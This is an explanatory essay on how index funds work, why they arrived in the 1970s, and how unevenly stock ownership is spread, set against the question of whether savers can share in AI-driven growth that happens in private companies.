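# Index funds, private companies and who shares in the gains from AI

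## What an index fund holds and why it earns the market's return

An index fund is an investment fund that holds the shares on a published list, called an index, in the proportions the list gives, without trying to pick the better ones. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has issued a million shares, the owner of one share owns a millionth of the company and receives a millionth of any profit it pays out. Firms such as S&P and MSCI draw up indexes by public rules. The best-known index, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large American companies. Index funds became available to ordinary savers in the 1970s, and savers can now own a small part of hundreds or thousands of companies for a yearly fee of a few hundredths of a percent of their investment.

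Almost every stock index includes only listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, and their owners usually face restrictions on selling them. A private company becomes listed through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

An index fund therefore owns only listed companies, and between 2024 and 2026 several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) asked whether that still gives savers a share of economic growth. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that most of the growth in an upheaval like the Industrial Revolution goes to new firms, so investors who own only established ones fall behind, and that no fund can buy into every start-up. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that young companies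 often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors own them. In a 2026 podcast, Patel wondered whether savers had enjoyed a "brief golden window", from the creation of index funds until about five years earlier, in which they could own a share of the economy and keep pace with it.

Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, answered Patel with two cases. If AI resembles electricity, most of the benefit goes to the companies that use it, which an index fund already holds. If it resembles social media, a few platforms keep the benefit, and savers need shares in them. Trammell, also on the podcast, thought indexing was still "not that hard". They disagree about which companies a fund can hold. Holding all of them matters so much because of how an index fund earns its return.

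### Weighting by market capitalisation

A company's market capitalisation is the price of one share times the number of shares, or what the whole company would cost at today's price. Most large stock indexes weight companies by it. (Many count only the shares that outside investors can trade, a refinement that leaves the logic alone.)

A hypothetical stock exchange lists only a bakery chain, a railway and a chip maker, together worth $1 billion. Over a year, the bakery chain's share price halves, the railway's stays the same and the chip maker's doubles.

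| Company | Shares | Price at start | Value at start | Weight at start | Price after a year | Value after a year | Weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery chain | 10 million | $10 | $100 million | 10% | $5 | $50 million | 3% |
| Railway | 5 million | $60 | $300 million | 30% | $60 | $300 million | 19% |
| Chip maker | 20 million | $30 | $600 million | 60% | $60 | $1,200 million | 77% |

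A fund with $1 million can afford a thousandth of this market, so at the start of the year it buys a thousandth of each company: 10,000 bakery shares, 5,000 railway shares and 20,000 chip shares. A year later the market has gained 55% and is worth $1.55 billion. The fund's shares are now worth $50,000, $300,000 and $1.2 million, a total of $1.55 million, so it has also gained 55%. The chip maker now makes up 77% of the fund, the same as its weight in the market, although the fund has not traded since its first purchase.

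If a fund owns the same fraction *f* of every company, its holding in a company with *n* shares at price *p* is worth *f* × *n* × *p*, and the whole fund is worth *f* times the value of the market. Dividing the first by the second gives the company's weight in the fund. The *f* cancels, so this weight equals the company's weight in the market, however far prices have moved.

Other weighting rules lack this property. A fund designed to hold equal amounts of all three companies would start with $333,333 in each and end the year with about $167,000 in the bakery, $333,000 in the railway and $667,000 in the chip maker. To restore equal amounts, it would have to sell about $278,000 of chip shares and buy more of the other two, and it would have to trade again after every large price move.

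Equal weighting has sometimes earned higher returns than weighting by market capitalisation. In an interview with Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, published in *Can You Identify Winning Stocks in Advance?* (Lefkovitz, 2026), an audience member said that equal-weighted indexes had beaten capitalisation-weighted ones since the 1970s. Bessembinder did not dispute this. He said that small firms have earned higher average returns than large ones in some periods, and that an equal-weighted fund holds more of them. The case for weighting by market capitalisation is that it gives the return of the whole market at very little trading cost, even if another rule might return more.

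### Sharpe's arithmetic

A fund that owns a thousandth of everything in the market earns the market's return almost by definition. It is less obvious that all the other investors, taken together, cannot do better. The American economist William Sharpe argued this in a short 1991 article, "The Arithmetic of Active Management".

1. Choose a market, meaning a fixed set of securities, and a period of time.
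2. Sort every owner of those securities into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in the market's own proportions. Active investors are all the rest, including a founder who owns a single company and an amateur who trades at the weekend.
3. Between them the two groups own the whole market. The market's return is therefore the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by the money each group had invested at the start.
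4. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs, because they hold the market in miniature.
5. If the average of two numbers equals one of them, it equals the other as well. The average dollar in active hands therefore earns the market's return too, before costs.
6. Active investors pay more for research and for trading. After costs, the average active dollar earns less than the average passive dollar.

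Suppose passive investors own $400 million of the three companies' $1 billion market and active investors own the other $600 million. When the market rises 55% to $1.55 billion, the passive investors' share rises to $620 million. That leaves $930 million for the active investors, who have also gained 55% as a group. Some of them held only the chip maker and doubled their money. They could do so only because other active investors held less of the chip maker than its weight in the market, and more of the railway or the bakery.

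Sharpe's argument limits what active investors can earn as a group, weighted by the dollars they invest, but a skilled fund manager can still beat the market. A simple average across managers, which counts a tiny fund as much as a giant one, can be higher or lower than Sharpe's figure without contradicting him. Active investors also include amateurs, and if they trade badly, professionals can gain at their expense.

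*Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, a 2018 paper by the Danish economist Lasse Heje Pedersen, cites research in which managers of institutional money, such as pension funds, beat their benchmarks by 0.42% a year after fees. Mutual funds, which serve ordinary savers, have a poorer record. Depending on the sample and the benchmark, they either matched the market before fees and trailed it after fees, or beat it before fees and matched it after. Pedersen's explanation is that finding a good manager, like finding a good stock, takes money and effort, and large institutions can better afford the search.

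### Why index holders must sometimes trade

Pedersen mainly wanted to dispute step 5. He argued that people confuse two kinds of passive investor, one who holds everything at its market weight and one who never trades. The two are nearly the same when the set of companies is fixed. But companies list, issue shares, buy them back and disappear, and each time an investor who wants market weights has to buy or sell.

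Suppose a robot maker now joins the three companies, with 10 million shares at $45. The market grows from $1.55 billion to $2 billion, and the fund, with its $1.55 million, can no longer afford a thousandth of it. To return to market weights, the fund sells 22.5% of each of its three holdings and spends the $348,750 on 7,750 shares of the robot maker. If active investors bought those shares at $40 in the IPO a few days earlier, they made $38,750 that the fund missed. The average active dollar has then beaten the average passive dollar before costs, contrary to Sharpe's fifth step.

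Sharpe was right about any single period if passive investors already hold stocks in market proportions when it begins. He mentioned in a footnote the trading needed to reach those proportions. Pedersen objects that real investors hold stocks over many periods in a row and have to pay for the adjustments between them.

Suppose an investor bought every listed American stock in 1926, then neither traded nor reinvested dividends. Ten years later, her fraction of the market would have fallen to about 60% of its original size, because new shares had diluted her stake. Pedersen calculates that staying at market weights from 1926 to 2015 required turnover of 7.6% of the portfolio a year, although 2.4 percentage points of that came from mergers and similar events that may require no trade.

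Pedersen offers only rough figures for this cost. Shares in American IPOs have on average been sold 10% to 20% too cheaply. New listings add about 1.2% to the market each year, so an investor who misses the IPOs and buys afterwards gives up about 0.18% a year. Funds that follow a particular index also lose money when the index provider announces that it will add a stock, because other investors buy the stock first and sell it to the funds at a higher price. The economist Antti Petajisto, whom Pedersen quotes, estimated in 2011 that the lower bound of this second cost was 0.21% to 0.28% a year for the S&P 500. The index's own return includes this loss, so a saver can't detect it by comparing a fund with its index.

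Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment firm that sells active management, so he has an interest in the answer. Yet he concedes most of what matters to a small saver. He calls the low-cost index fund "one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance" and accepts that ordinary funds have charged at least as much as their managers added. An article from the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, defends active management more forcefully, arguing that judging it by Sharpe's method is like judging research spending in a world with nothing left to invent. That is a fair point about what active investors do for the economy, which is to decide which new companies get money and at what price, but it is not a reason for any particular saver to pay them.

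Part of Pedersen's objection is directly relevant to the worry about AI. A successful company typically starts out private, lists some years later, and enters the main indexes later still. Active investors can own it at every stage, but an index fund buys it only when it enters the index.

### A few companies make most of the gain

Whether a late purchase matters depends on how unevenly companies grow, and they grow very unevenly. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) examined all 25,967 common stocks on the three main American exchanges from July 1926 to December 2016. It calculated what a buyer would have earned by holding each stock, with dividends reinvested, from its first appearance in the data until it left the exchange or the period ended, and compared this with the return over the same months on one-month Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government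 and about as safe as an investment gets.

Only 42.6% of the stocks beat Treasury bills. Slightly more than half failed to make any money, and the most common result, with returns rounded to the nearest 5%, was a total loss. The median stock stayed on the exchange for seven and a half years. The worst results came from the 9,187 stocks that the exchanges delisted, of which 6.8% beat Treasury bills, compared with 63% of those that left through a merger or something similar. Bessembinder remarks that this is of limited comfort to an investor who cannot tell in advance how a company will leave the exchange.

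He also calculated, in dollars, how much more each company's shareholders had earned than they would have from Treasury bills. The total for about 25,300 companies was nearly $35 trillion. Five companies (Exxon Mobil, Apple, Microsoft, General Electric and IBM) accounted for a tenth of it, the top 90 for over half, and the top 1,092, about 4% of the companies, for all of it.

Many companies outside the 4% also made money for their shareholders, but other companies' losses roughly offset those gains. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026), which extends the data to the end of 2025, counts 29,081 companies and a net gain of $91 trillion. Of these companies, 17,197 left their shareholders a total of $10.7 trillion worse off than Treasury bills would have. Another 10,802 together earned just enough to offset that loss. The remaining 1,082, or 3.7%, account for the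 net gain.

The concentration has also grown. Half of the century's net gain now comes from 46 companies, compared with 89 when the same calculation stops in 2016. From 2017 to 2025, 13 companies made half of the $48 trillion net gain, and a fund that owned every American listed company except those 13 would have missed that half. Gains are concentrated worldwide too. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* summarises a study of 64,000 global stocks from 1991 to 2020, in which 2.4% of companies made all of the net gain.

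Some of this lopsidedness comes from compounding alone. In a simple example from Bessembinder, a stock rises or falls 20% each year with equal probability. After two years, it has a one in four chance of being up 44%, a one in two chance of being down 4%, and a one in four chance of being down 36%. The average return is zero, but the owner loses money three times out of four. The largest possible gain keeps growing with each further year, while the loss can never exceed 100%. In his simulations of riskier stocks over ten years, the average return was 82%, while the median stock lost 85%.

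Owning the whole market is therefore safer than owning a few companies. An investor who holds a great many of these coin-flip stocks almost always gets close to the average return, while holding just one offers the same expected return but with a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a disappointing result. Bessembinder tested this on real data by simulating an investor who held one randomly chosen stock each month from 1926 to 2016. The investor trailed the market in 96% of the simulations and Treasury bills in 73%.

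Adding a few more stocks doesn't help much. A portfolio of 50 companies drawn at random from the 29,081 has a 92% chance of including none of the 46 biggest winners. This is only a rough guide to the odds, because the companies were listed at different times and no investor could have chosen from the whole century's listings at once. An index fund avoids the problem because it owns each of the 46 from the day the index admits it.

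Winning stocks are hard to identify in advance. Bessembinder tried, using the accounting and price data available to a financial economist, and told Lefkovitz that there was "essentially nothing there". Looking back over a decade, he found that the best stocks belonged to companies whose income had grown fast, which makes sense but doesn't help a saver choose stocks beforehand. Holding on to a winner is also difficult. Apple and Amazon each lost around 90% of their value when the dot-com bubble burst.

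These findings do not prove that picking stocks is foolish. An investor with real foresight can gain more when returns are more lopsided, and Bessembinder allows that some investors may reasonably prefer a small chance of a very large gain to a likely average return. Small companies also drive much of the result, since most large ones do beat Treasury bills. But there is little in his data to suggest that a saver with no special knowledge should hold a few stocks rather than many.

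Bessembinder's data on a company begin when it lists on a stock exchange. Lefkovitz raised the example of SpaceX, which held its IPO in June 2026 after about 24 years as a private company. Bessembinder said he had only "loose thoughts" about this, but companies that stay private longer are bigger when they enter his data, and he expects that alone to concentrate the measured gains in fewer companies. Neither his totals nor an index fund's return includes what such a company gained before its IPO.

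### What fees take

The costs in Sharpe's sixth step are only a percent or two a year, but they add up to a significant sum over a working life. Morrow (2026), in *The last century was great for US stocks*, quotes Bessembinder's figure of 10.1% a year for American stocks from 1926 to 2025, which is about 7% a year after inflation of roughly 3%. Suppose one investor puts $10,000 for 30 years into a fund that charges 0.05% a year, and another puts the same sum into one that charges 1.5%. Suppose also that both funds earn the same return before fees, as the average passive and active dollar do in Sharpe's argument.

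| Return before fees | Final value at 0.05% a year | Final value at 1.5% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (after inflation) | $75,100 | $49,800 | $25,200 |
| 10.1% (before inflation) | $176,900 | $118,800 | $58,100 |

The more expensive fund leaves its owner with about a third less money in both rows. The fee comes out of the whole balance every year, and money paid in fees in the third year cannot grow for the other 27. The fraction lost barely depends on the market's return. If stocks returned only 3% a year, the more expensive fund would still end up about 35% behind. Nobody can promise the next generation 7%, and Bessembinder described the last 40 years in the US as amazing by historical standards.

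Pedersen's hidden costs matter here, but they aren't decisive. Suppose the index fund loses 0.28% a year on top of its fee, the top of Petajisto's range for the minimum cost, while the 1.5% fund's return is unchanged. At a 7% return, the index fund then grows to about $69,400, which is still $19,500 more than the 1.5% fund. The true cost may be higher, but it would have to reach 1.45% a year, about five times as much, for the two funds to finish level. With the cost at 0.28%, the 1.5% fund's managers could close the gap only by beating the market by more than 1% a year before fees for 30 years, and the saver would have to choose those managers at the start.

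### What the method requires

Everything so far has assumed a stock exchange. Without one, indexing runs into trouble at three points.

A fund can own the same fraction of every company only if someone can list every company and the number of shares each has issued. Exchanges and disclosure rules supply this information for listed companies. But the full market portfolio ought to include private companies and real estate as well, and Pedersen notes that nobody knows everything it contains. So an index provider chooses part of the whole and calls it the market. Sharpe's argument holds for whichever part is chosen, even a list that left out the fastest-growing companies in the country. A fund tracking that list would earn the return of the remaining companies. Millidge's and Patel's objections concern this gap between the market as the index defines it and the rest of the economy.

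Each company on the list also needs a market price, because the weights are calculated from prices. An index fund does no research and accepts the prices set by other investors' trading. Pedersen asks what would happen if all investors did the same. New companies could then sell their shares at any price, since every investor would buy a fixed fraction without evaluating them. He expects a boom in worthless companies, then bankruptcies, and then a market in which even good companies cannot raise money. Index funds therefore depend on some investors being active, though Pedersen does not say how many are needed to prevent this.

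Finally, the fund has to be able to buy the shares. On an exchange, the seller doesn't care who the buyer is, and a fund that wants a thousandth of a company can buy it at the going price. A private company, however, chooses its investors. Pedersen concludes that nobody can be passive in private markets, because nobody can insist on joining every deal on the same terms as everyone else. Even an investor who could ask for a fixed fraction of every deal would do badly, because of a problem already seen in IPOs. Informed investors crowd in when shares are underpriced and stay away when they are overpriced, so she would get only part of her order in the good deals and all of it in the bad ones.

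## Why index funds arrived only in the 1970s and how many people they reached

By the 1920s the New York Stock Exchange had everything an index fund needs: a list of companies, a price for each and shares that anyone could buy. But the first index fund did not open until 1971, and it served only one company's pension plan. Ordinary savers could not invest in one until 1976. Several obstacles caused the delay, and some mattered much more than others.

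### Pooled investing before indexing

By the 1970s, small investors had been pooling their money for a century. In 1868 the Foreign & Colonial Government Trust opened in London, sold certificates to the public and spent the proceeds on 18 foreign and colonial government bonds. In its prospectus, the trust promised "the investor of moderate means the same advantages as the large capitalists", chiefly a smaller loss if any one government defaulted. Other British trusts followed, and some bought American railway bonds. These trusts spread risk as an index fund does, but their trustees chose the bonds themselves instead of following a published list, so savers were paying for the trustees' judgement.

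The American mutual fund dates from 1924, when Massachusetts Investors Trust opened with about 45 stocks that its managers had picked. A mutual fund issues new shares to any investor who wants them and buys them back on demand at a price based on the value of its holdings.

Corporate Leaders Trust, which opened in 1935, came closer to an index fund. It bought the same number of shares in each of 30 large American companies, and its rules forbade anyone to choose new ones, which kept it cheap. But its owners were left holding the leading companies of 1935, and a newer company could enter only through a merger or a spin-off. Pedersen distinguished this kind of passive investor, who never trades, from the kind who holds the whole market.

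### Data and theory

Until the 1960s nobody knew what the average stock had returned. The Dow Jones Industrial Average tracked the prices of a few large companies and left out dividends, which made up a large part of what shareholders earned. In 1960 the broker Merrill Lynch, which wanted to advertise shares to the public, gave the University of Chicago money to find out. James Lorie and Lawrence Fisher collected prices and dividends for every common stock on the New York Stock Exchange since 1926. In 1964 they reported that an investor who had put equal sums into all of them, reinvested the dividends and paid no tax would have earned about 9% a year up to 1960. CFA Institute's *A Pillar of Modern Finance Turns 50* (2021) calls their study a critical influence on the first index fund. Bessembinder's century of returns begins in 1926 because he uses the same database.

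Researchers could now also compare professional investors with the market. The economist Michael Jensen did this in 1968 for 115 mutual funds. Between 1945 and 1964, the funds had trailed the market by an average of about 1.1% a year, after expenses and adjusting for risk.

Theory developed alongside the data. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the risk of a whole portfolio. Suppose an investor puts equal sums into *n* stocks, each with the same volatility *s* (how widely its yearly returns spread around their average) and each pair with the same correlation *r* (how closely the two move together, where 1 means in perfect step). The volatility of the portfolio is then

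*s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*).

If each stock has a volatility of 40% and each pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.25, a portfolio split equally among ten stocks has a volatility of 23%, and one split among 500 has just over 20%. If the stocks also have equal expected returns, holding more of them reduces risk without lowering the expected return, until the only risk left comes from movements that all stocks share.

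In 1964 Sharpe showed that if all investors make the same forecasts and can borrow and lend at the same rate, they all want the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much of their money they put into it. Every share must have an owner, so that mix must be the market itself. In 1970 Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist, gathered the evidence that share prices already reflect the available information. If they do, nobody can expect to gain by picking stocks.

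Real investors make different forecasts, but an index fund doesn't depend on their agreement. Such a fund was proposed before most of this theory was developed. InvestmentNews' *The secret history of index mutual funds* (2016) recounts that the economist Edward Renshaw and a student, Paul Feldstein, suggested an "unmanaged investment company" in 1960. They observed that many funds failed to beat the Dow, that savers could not tell beforehand which ones would, and that a fund without advisers would be cheaper. A few months later, John Bogle replied in the same journal under the name John B. Armstrong, warning that tracking an index would cost too much in trading. Bogle was then an executive at the fund manager Wellington and later founded Vanguard.

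Index funds did not strictly need the theory of the 1950s and 1960s to justify them, because Sharpe's arithmetic, published only in 1991, assumes nothing about forecasts or how well the market sets prices. The theory probably mattered more because it drew serious economists to the idea and gave banks and pension managers some confidence in it. But AT&T seems to have acted on its own records. It reviewed the managers of its pension fund, found that only 20% of them had beaten the S&P 500, and moved $120 million into index funds.

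### The Samsonite fund

In the 1960s the bank Wells Fargo hired John McQuown, an engineer who was among the first to analyse stocks by computer, to lead a research group. He brought in Fama, Sharpe and other academics as advisers. Some colleagues were hostile, because McQuown thought the work the bank paid its analysts to do was a waste of money. The first client was the luggage maker Samsonite. Keith Shwayder, whose family owned the company and who had ties to the University of Chicago, wanted to put $6 million of its pension money into a fund that tracked the entire market.

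The fund opened in July 1971. According to Financial Advisor, it held equal amounts of all the companies then on the New York Stock Exchange, about 1,500. Lorie and Fisher had also measured the market by assuming an equal sum in every stock. A study can simply assume this, but a real fund has to keep buying and selling shares to restore the equal amounts as prices move, which a fund weighted by market capitalisation does not have to do.

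The fund's small size made this worse. With $6 million in 1,500 companies, it had $4,000 in each, or 100 shares at $40. If the typical stock rose or fell by 10% relative to the others in one quarter, the fund would have had to make about 1,500 trades to restore equal amounts. These trades would have averaged $400, or ten shares, and totaled only $600,000. The standard order on the exchange was 100 shares, and investors who traded fewer usually paid an extra charge.

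InvestmentNews reports that one member of the team called the fund "a nightmare". In 1976 Wells Fargo moved Samsonite's money into a fund that held the S&P 500 companies in proportion to their market values. By then Wells Fargo had competitors. Rex Sinquefield, a former investment officer at American National Bank in Chicago, told Zweig in *Birth of the Index Mutual Fund* that the bank was running about $300 million in index funds by June 1975. American National and a third firm, Batterymarch, promoted sampling, in which a fund buys a representative selection of an index's stocks and avoids many of the smallest orders.

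Computers helped with all of this, but mainly with the research and the bookkeeping. To apply Markowitz's method to 1,500 stocks, an analyst needs a correlation for each of more than 1.1 million pairs, far too many to calculate on a desk calculator. An index fund needs only prices and numbers of shares. Clerks could have kept those records for a few hundred companies, but it would have been expensive for a fund that took in and paid out savers' money every day.

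Brokerage commissions took longer to fall. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged fixed minimum rates since the 18th century, and a fund that buys hundreds of stocks pays a commission on each one. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, abolished the fixed rates on May 1, 1975. Large investors soon paid much less, and discount brokers emerged to serve small ones. Three firms had already started index funds for pension plans under the fixed rates. A fund weighted by market capitalisation pays most of its commissions when new money arrives, so pension plans that invested a large sum and left it alone could afford them. The 1975 change mattered more for funds open to the public.

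### A seller for ordinary savers

Few firms had reason to offer savers an index fund, because its selling point was that savers should stop paying for stock picking. In November 1975 an analyst at a Boston bank said of index funds, "I hope the damn things fail", because many analysts would lose their jobs if the funds succeeded. Banks also faced a legal barrier, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in April 1971 that a bank could not sell the public a pooled fund that competed with mutual funds. Wells Fargo could therefore manage an indexed portfolio for Samsonite's pension plan but could not sell an index fund to the public.

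In his 1974 article "Challenge to Judgment", the economist Paul Samuelson argued that the evidence gave most portfolio managers no reason to stay in business, and suggested they take up plumbing or teach Greek instead. He also urged someone to set up a cheap fund that followed the market. In August 1976 he complained in *Newsweek* that small savers still could not buy one.

Wellington's board had fired Bogle in 1974 after a merger went badly, but he remained chairman of the 11 mutual funds that Wellington ran. The funds' directors set up a new company, Vanguard, to do their administration, and made the funds its owners. Morningstar's *The index fund turns 50* explains that Wellington kept managing the investments, so Bogle could launch only an "unmanaged" fund. An index fund suited him, and because the funds' investors owned Vanguard through the funds, there were no outside shareholders who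 would lose money from low fees.

The First Index Investment Trust opened on August 31, 1976. Bogle had hoped to raise $150 million but got $11.3 million, which was enough to buy only 280 of the 500 stocks in the index. The investment banks that sold the fund offered to cancel it and return the money, but Bogle refused. Brokers took a sales charge of as much as 6%, equal to 120 years of fees at 0.05% a year. Vanguard dropped the charge about six months later.

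When the fund turned 50 in August 2026, it held $1.67 trillion. Most of the growth came late. Zweig gives the assets of all index funds as $511 million in 1985, $55 billion in 1995 and $868 billion in 2005. A long boom helped. American stocks returned about 18% a year from August 1982 to March 2000, which made it easier to sell funds that aimed only to match the market average. By the CFA Institute article's calculation, index funds held 8% of the money in American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds in 2000 and 40% in 2020.

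In a news release for the anniversary, Vanguard (2026) estimated that index funds had saved their investors about $570 billion in fees since 2000. The estimate assumes that all these investors would otherwise have paid the average active fund's fee. Some would surely have found cheaper funds or bought a few shares themselves. But competition from index funds has also pushed down the fees of active funds, and the estimate leaves out what investors in those funds saved as a result.

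### Could the Rockefellers have owned the economy?

Patel suggested that the descendants of families like the Rockefellers do not control everything today because, before index funds, it was very hard to own a share of the whole economy. He said the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires by now if they had been able to index it.

The sum is about right or far too low, depending on whether the heirs reinvested their dividends. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913, about 2.3% of that year's national output. The same percentage of output in 2025 was about $700 billion. Shareholders who reinvest everything earn more than the economy's growth rate. At Bessembinder's 10.1% a year, $1 billion in 1926 becomes about $15 trillion by the end of 2025 if the family reinvests every dividend, pays no tax and gives nothing away.

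A family that rich did not really need an index fund. In 1926, its clerks and brokers could have bought the same small fraction of each of the roughly 500 companies with common stock on the New York Stock Exchange, then mostly left the shares alone. The Standard Statistics Company, a forerunner of S&P, was already publishing an index weighted by market value. But the family had little reason to think of doing this, because nobody had yet measured what the whole market returned. Like a modern index fund, this approach would also have left out unlisted companies, which made up much of American business. Ford Motor, for example, sold no shares to the public until 1956.

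The Rockefellers began with one of the century's great winners, though Patel's explanation would suggest they missed them. Exxon Mobil, which descends from two pieces of Rockefeller's Standard Oil, was among the five companies that made a tenth of the shareholder gains in Bessembinder's first study. Other causes explain more of the fortune's relative decline. Rockefeller gave away more than $500 million, many heirs divided the rest, and the top federal estate tax rate was 77% from 1941 to 1976. Trammell similarly said in the same podcast that great fortunes have tended to go to children who squandered them or foundations that spent them. Patel is right that owning the market took more effort before the 1970s, but that effort was modest for the very rich, and index funds made a larger difference to people with a few thousand dollars.

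### How the funds reached savers

Many of those people came to own funds through their employers. A 1978 tax law led to the 401(k) plan, in which an employer takes part of a worker's pay before income tax and puts it into funds that the worker picks from a short list. EBRI, an institute that studies employee benefits, looked at American families in the middle 60% by wealth and found that between 1992 and 2022, retirement accounts grew as a share of financial assets in every group it examined. In 2025, 54.9% of families had a 401(k) or an individual retirement account, with a median balance of $106,000 (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*).

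Workers are much more likely to join a workplace retirement plan if their employer enrols them automatically. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to do this for new employees, who could choose to leave. The plan's participation rate was 86% among employees hired under the new rule, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before. Many of the new participants kept the default investment, a money market fund, which holds safe short-term loans and no shares. After US regulators changed the rules on default investments in 2007, employers mostly switched to funds that mix shares and bonds according to the worker's age. A 2022 law requires most new workplace plans to enrol workers automatically, and Vanguard wants Congress to extend the requirement to existing plans.

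British employers began automatic enrolment in 2012. By 2021, 79% of employees had a workplace pension, up from 47%, in official statistics.

Exchange-traded funds gave people another way to invest. Their shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy them as easily as shares in a single company. The first American one opened in 1993 and tracks the S&P 500. ICI's *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States* reports that of the 76 million American households that own funds of any kind, about 20 million now own exchange-traded funds.

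### How many families own stock

In 1952, researchers conducting the New York Stock Exchange's first count of American shareholders found about 6.5 million, or 4% of the population. The best modern record is the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the Federal Reserve has interviewed families every three years since 1989. The survey counts families as stock owners if they hold shares directly or through a mutual fund or retirement account.

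About a third of families owned stocks in some form in 1989, and just over half did in 2001. The percentage then stopped rising for almost two decades. It was 48.9% in 2013, according to the personal finance site HumbleDollar, and 53% in 2019. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, by the journalist David Beren (2026), reports that it rose to 58% in 2022 and fell to 56% in 2025. The percentage that owned individual shares rose from 15.2% in 2019 to 21% in 2022, then fell to 19% in 2025. The Fed thinks that part of the jump in 2022 was temporary.

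Index funds did not turn many non-owners into stock owners. Most of the increase in ownership came before 2001, when index funds held less than a tenth of the money in American funds. From 2001 to 2019, as indexing grew into a business of several trillion dollars, the percentage of families with stock barely moved. Workplace plans brought in most of the new owners, and at first their money went largely into funds run by stock pickers. Index funds then took over much of that money and made ownership cheaper for people who already had it. The saving was worth a third of a saver's final balance in the comparison of a 0.05% fee with a 1.5% fee. By offering low fees, index funds may also have kept the percentage of families with stock from falling after the crash of 2008.

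The Fed's survey is a safer guide to the trend than the fund industry's own numbers, which look better. According to ICI (2025), the trade association of American fund companies, the share of middle-income households with mutual funds rose from 43% in 2005 to 57% in 2025. But ICI changed its survey method in 2022, and its *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025) attributes the higher numbers since then to that change.

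### Who owns how much

A family with $500 in a retirement fund counts as a stock owner in these surveys, just as a billionaire does. Trammell reports how American households' stock was divided among wealth groups in 2023. The last column of the table shows each group's average holding as a multiple of the national average, calculated by dividing the group's share of the stock by its share of households.

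| Households by wealth | Share of all stock | Average holding (national average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

Economists often summarise a table like this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stock. Listed shares are among the most unequally distributed forms of wealth.

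The figures for late 2026 are similar. The richest 1% own more than half of American stock wealth, according to *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026). They own 88 times as much as the whole bottom half, according to *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026). If both used the same Fed data, as seems likely, the bottom half owns about 0.6%. An average household in the richest 1% then owns 4,400 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. When a general rise in share prices adds $100 to household wealth, about 60 cents goes to the bottom half.

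*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the richest 10% now own 88% of the stock that households hold outside retirement accounts. That is less than the 93% in Trammell's split, but ownership has not necessarily spread. The Fed revises these estimates when it completes a new survey, which may explain part or all of the difference.

Leaving out retirement accounts is a more serious problem, because many middle-income families have all their stock there. The economist Edward Wolff included them, along with mutual funds and trusts, in *Household Wealth Trends in the United States, 1962 to 2016* (2017), and still found that the richest 10% owned 84% of all stock in 2016. Retirement plans have given families in the middle some stock, but not a large share of the market.

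In other countries, share ownership varies with the pension system. In Germany, 12.1 million people held shares or stock funds in 2024, about 17% of those aged 14 and over, according to the Deutsches Aktieninstitut, which campaigns for share ownership. That is far below the American figure, even allowing for the fact that the American figure counts families rather than people. Germans can buy much the same index funds as Americans, and they save more of their income. But they expect a state pension paid from current workers' contributions, and they keep much of their savings in bank deposits and insurance policies.

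Individuals directly owned 54% of the value of Britain's listed shares in 1963 and less than 11% in 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. Foreign investors owned more than half by 2022. British savers also own shares through pension funds, so their true stake is larger, but cheap access to a market evidently does not keep it locally owned.

### Access and savings

A family may own no stock because it has no access to the market, has nothing to invest, or keeps its money elsewhere. Index funds address only the lack of access, which they have largely solved in the United States, at least for listed companies. A saver with a phone and a few dollars can buy a fund that holds the S&P 500. Workers whose employers offer no retirement plan can also buy one on their own, but without the automatic deductions that made so much difference in Madrian and Shea's study.

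Most of the remaining gap comes from a lack of savings. The median net worth of the poorest quarter of families was $3,500 in 2022, including cars. Even if such a family could invest all of it in an index fund and earn 7% a year after inflation, it would have only about $27,000 after 30 years. By Trammell's count, a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2025 only 63% of adults could cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. For the others, shares would be a poor use of the next $400, since they might have to sell when prices are low. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found moderate gains in income and wealth for most families, but also a growing group in financial stress.

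A rough calculation shows that better access alone would still leave the bottom half of American households with a small share of the stock market. That half holds 2.3% of household wealth, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026). If the bottom half sold every house and car it owned, paid off its debts and put the remaining money into stocks, it would own 2.3/33, or about 7%, of the stock that households hold, which is many times its present share.

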